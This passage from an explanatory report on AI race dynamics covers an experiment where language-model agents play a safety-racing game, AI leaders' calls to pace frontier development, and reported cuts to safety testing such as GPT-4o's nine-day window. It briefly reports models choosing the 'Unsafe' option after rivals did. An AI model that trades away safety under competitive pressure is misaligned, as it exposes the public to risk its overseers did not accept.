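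It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the game only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better. Even so, the models' choices are weak evidence about why human builders hurry. Those choices would matter more if companies let AI agents decide when a product was ready, because the choice of model or the wording of its instructions might then affect safety more than the size of anyone's reward would.

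### What AI companies say and do

Many people inside AI companies say they want help to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

In November, Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

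Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies get rules that serve their own interests instead of the public's. A leading company might want a delay that applies to everyone because it fears the race, or because it wants to protect its lead from challengers who can't afford the extra costs. The statements fit both motives, so they are weak evidence for either. A company's acceptance of a long delay that its rivals didn't accept would be stronger evidence that it fears the race. The employees' letter is slightly better evidence than the statements, because many of the signers presumably own stock that could lose value in a slowdown, but people who worry about the race were also the most likely to sign.

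Reports of what companies have done are more useful, although many rely on unnamed staff. In 2023, the New York Times quoted an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product tends to win in the long run.

The clearest reported case of shortened testing is OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the Wall Street Journal, staff had nine days for safety tests in spring 2024 because executives wanted to launch the model before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI told the Washington Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days to examine new OpenAI models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made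 its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, and a short test isn't always a poor one, but automation doesn't explain why the GPT-4o tests had to end before Google's conference.

OpenAI also allowed for competition in the safety policy it published that month. Under the policy, OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A company that follows such a policy behaves a little like the players who chose Unsafe after their rivals did.

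### Separating wealth from other motives

No published study appears to separate the effect of promised wealth on AI builders from the effects of prestige, power and fear of a rival. The executives who hurried the release of GPT-4o probably wanted revenue, attention and a lead over Google. Becker and Huselid's study of racing drivers comes closest to isolating the effect of money, but a driver who wins a larger prize may also win more fame.

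Researchers could fill part of the gap cheaply by repeating the AI-race game with prizes of 20, 100 and 500 units, with and without a payment for second place, and letting one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. They could also name some winners to the other participants and keep the rest anonymous, to compare the desire for money with the desire for recognition.

Researchers can't offer a $100 billion prize in a laboratory experiment. To learn how builders respond to fortunes of that size, they would have to observe what happens when a tax or a pledge changes the reward. If some companies had to share most of their gains and others didn't, outside auditors could compare how long each spent testing its models and how often it delayed a release.
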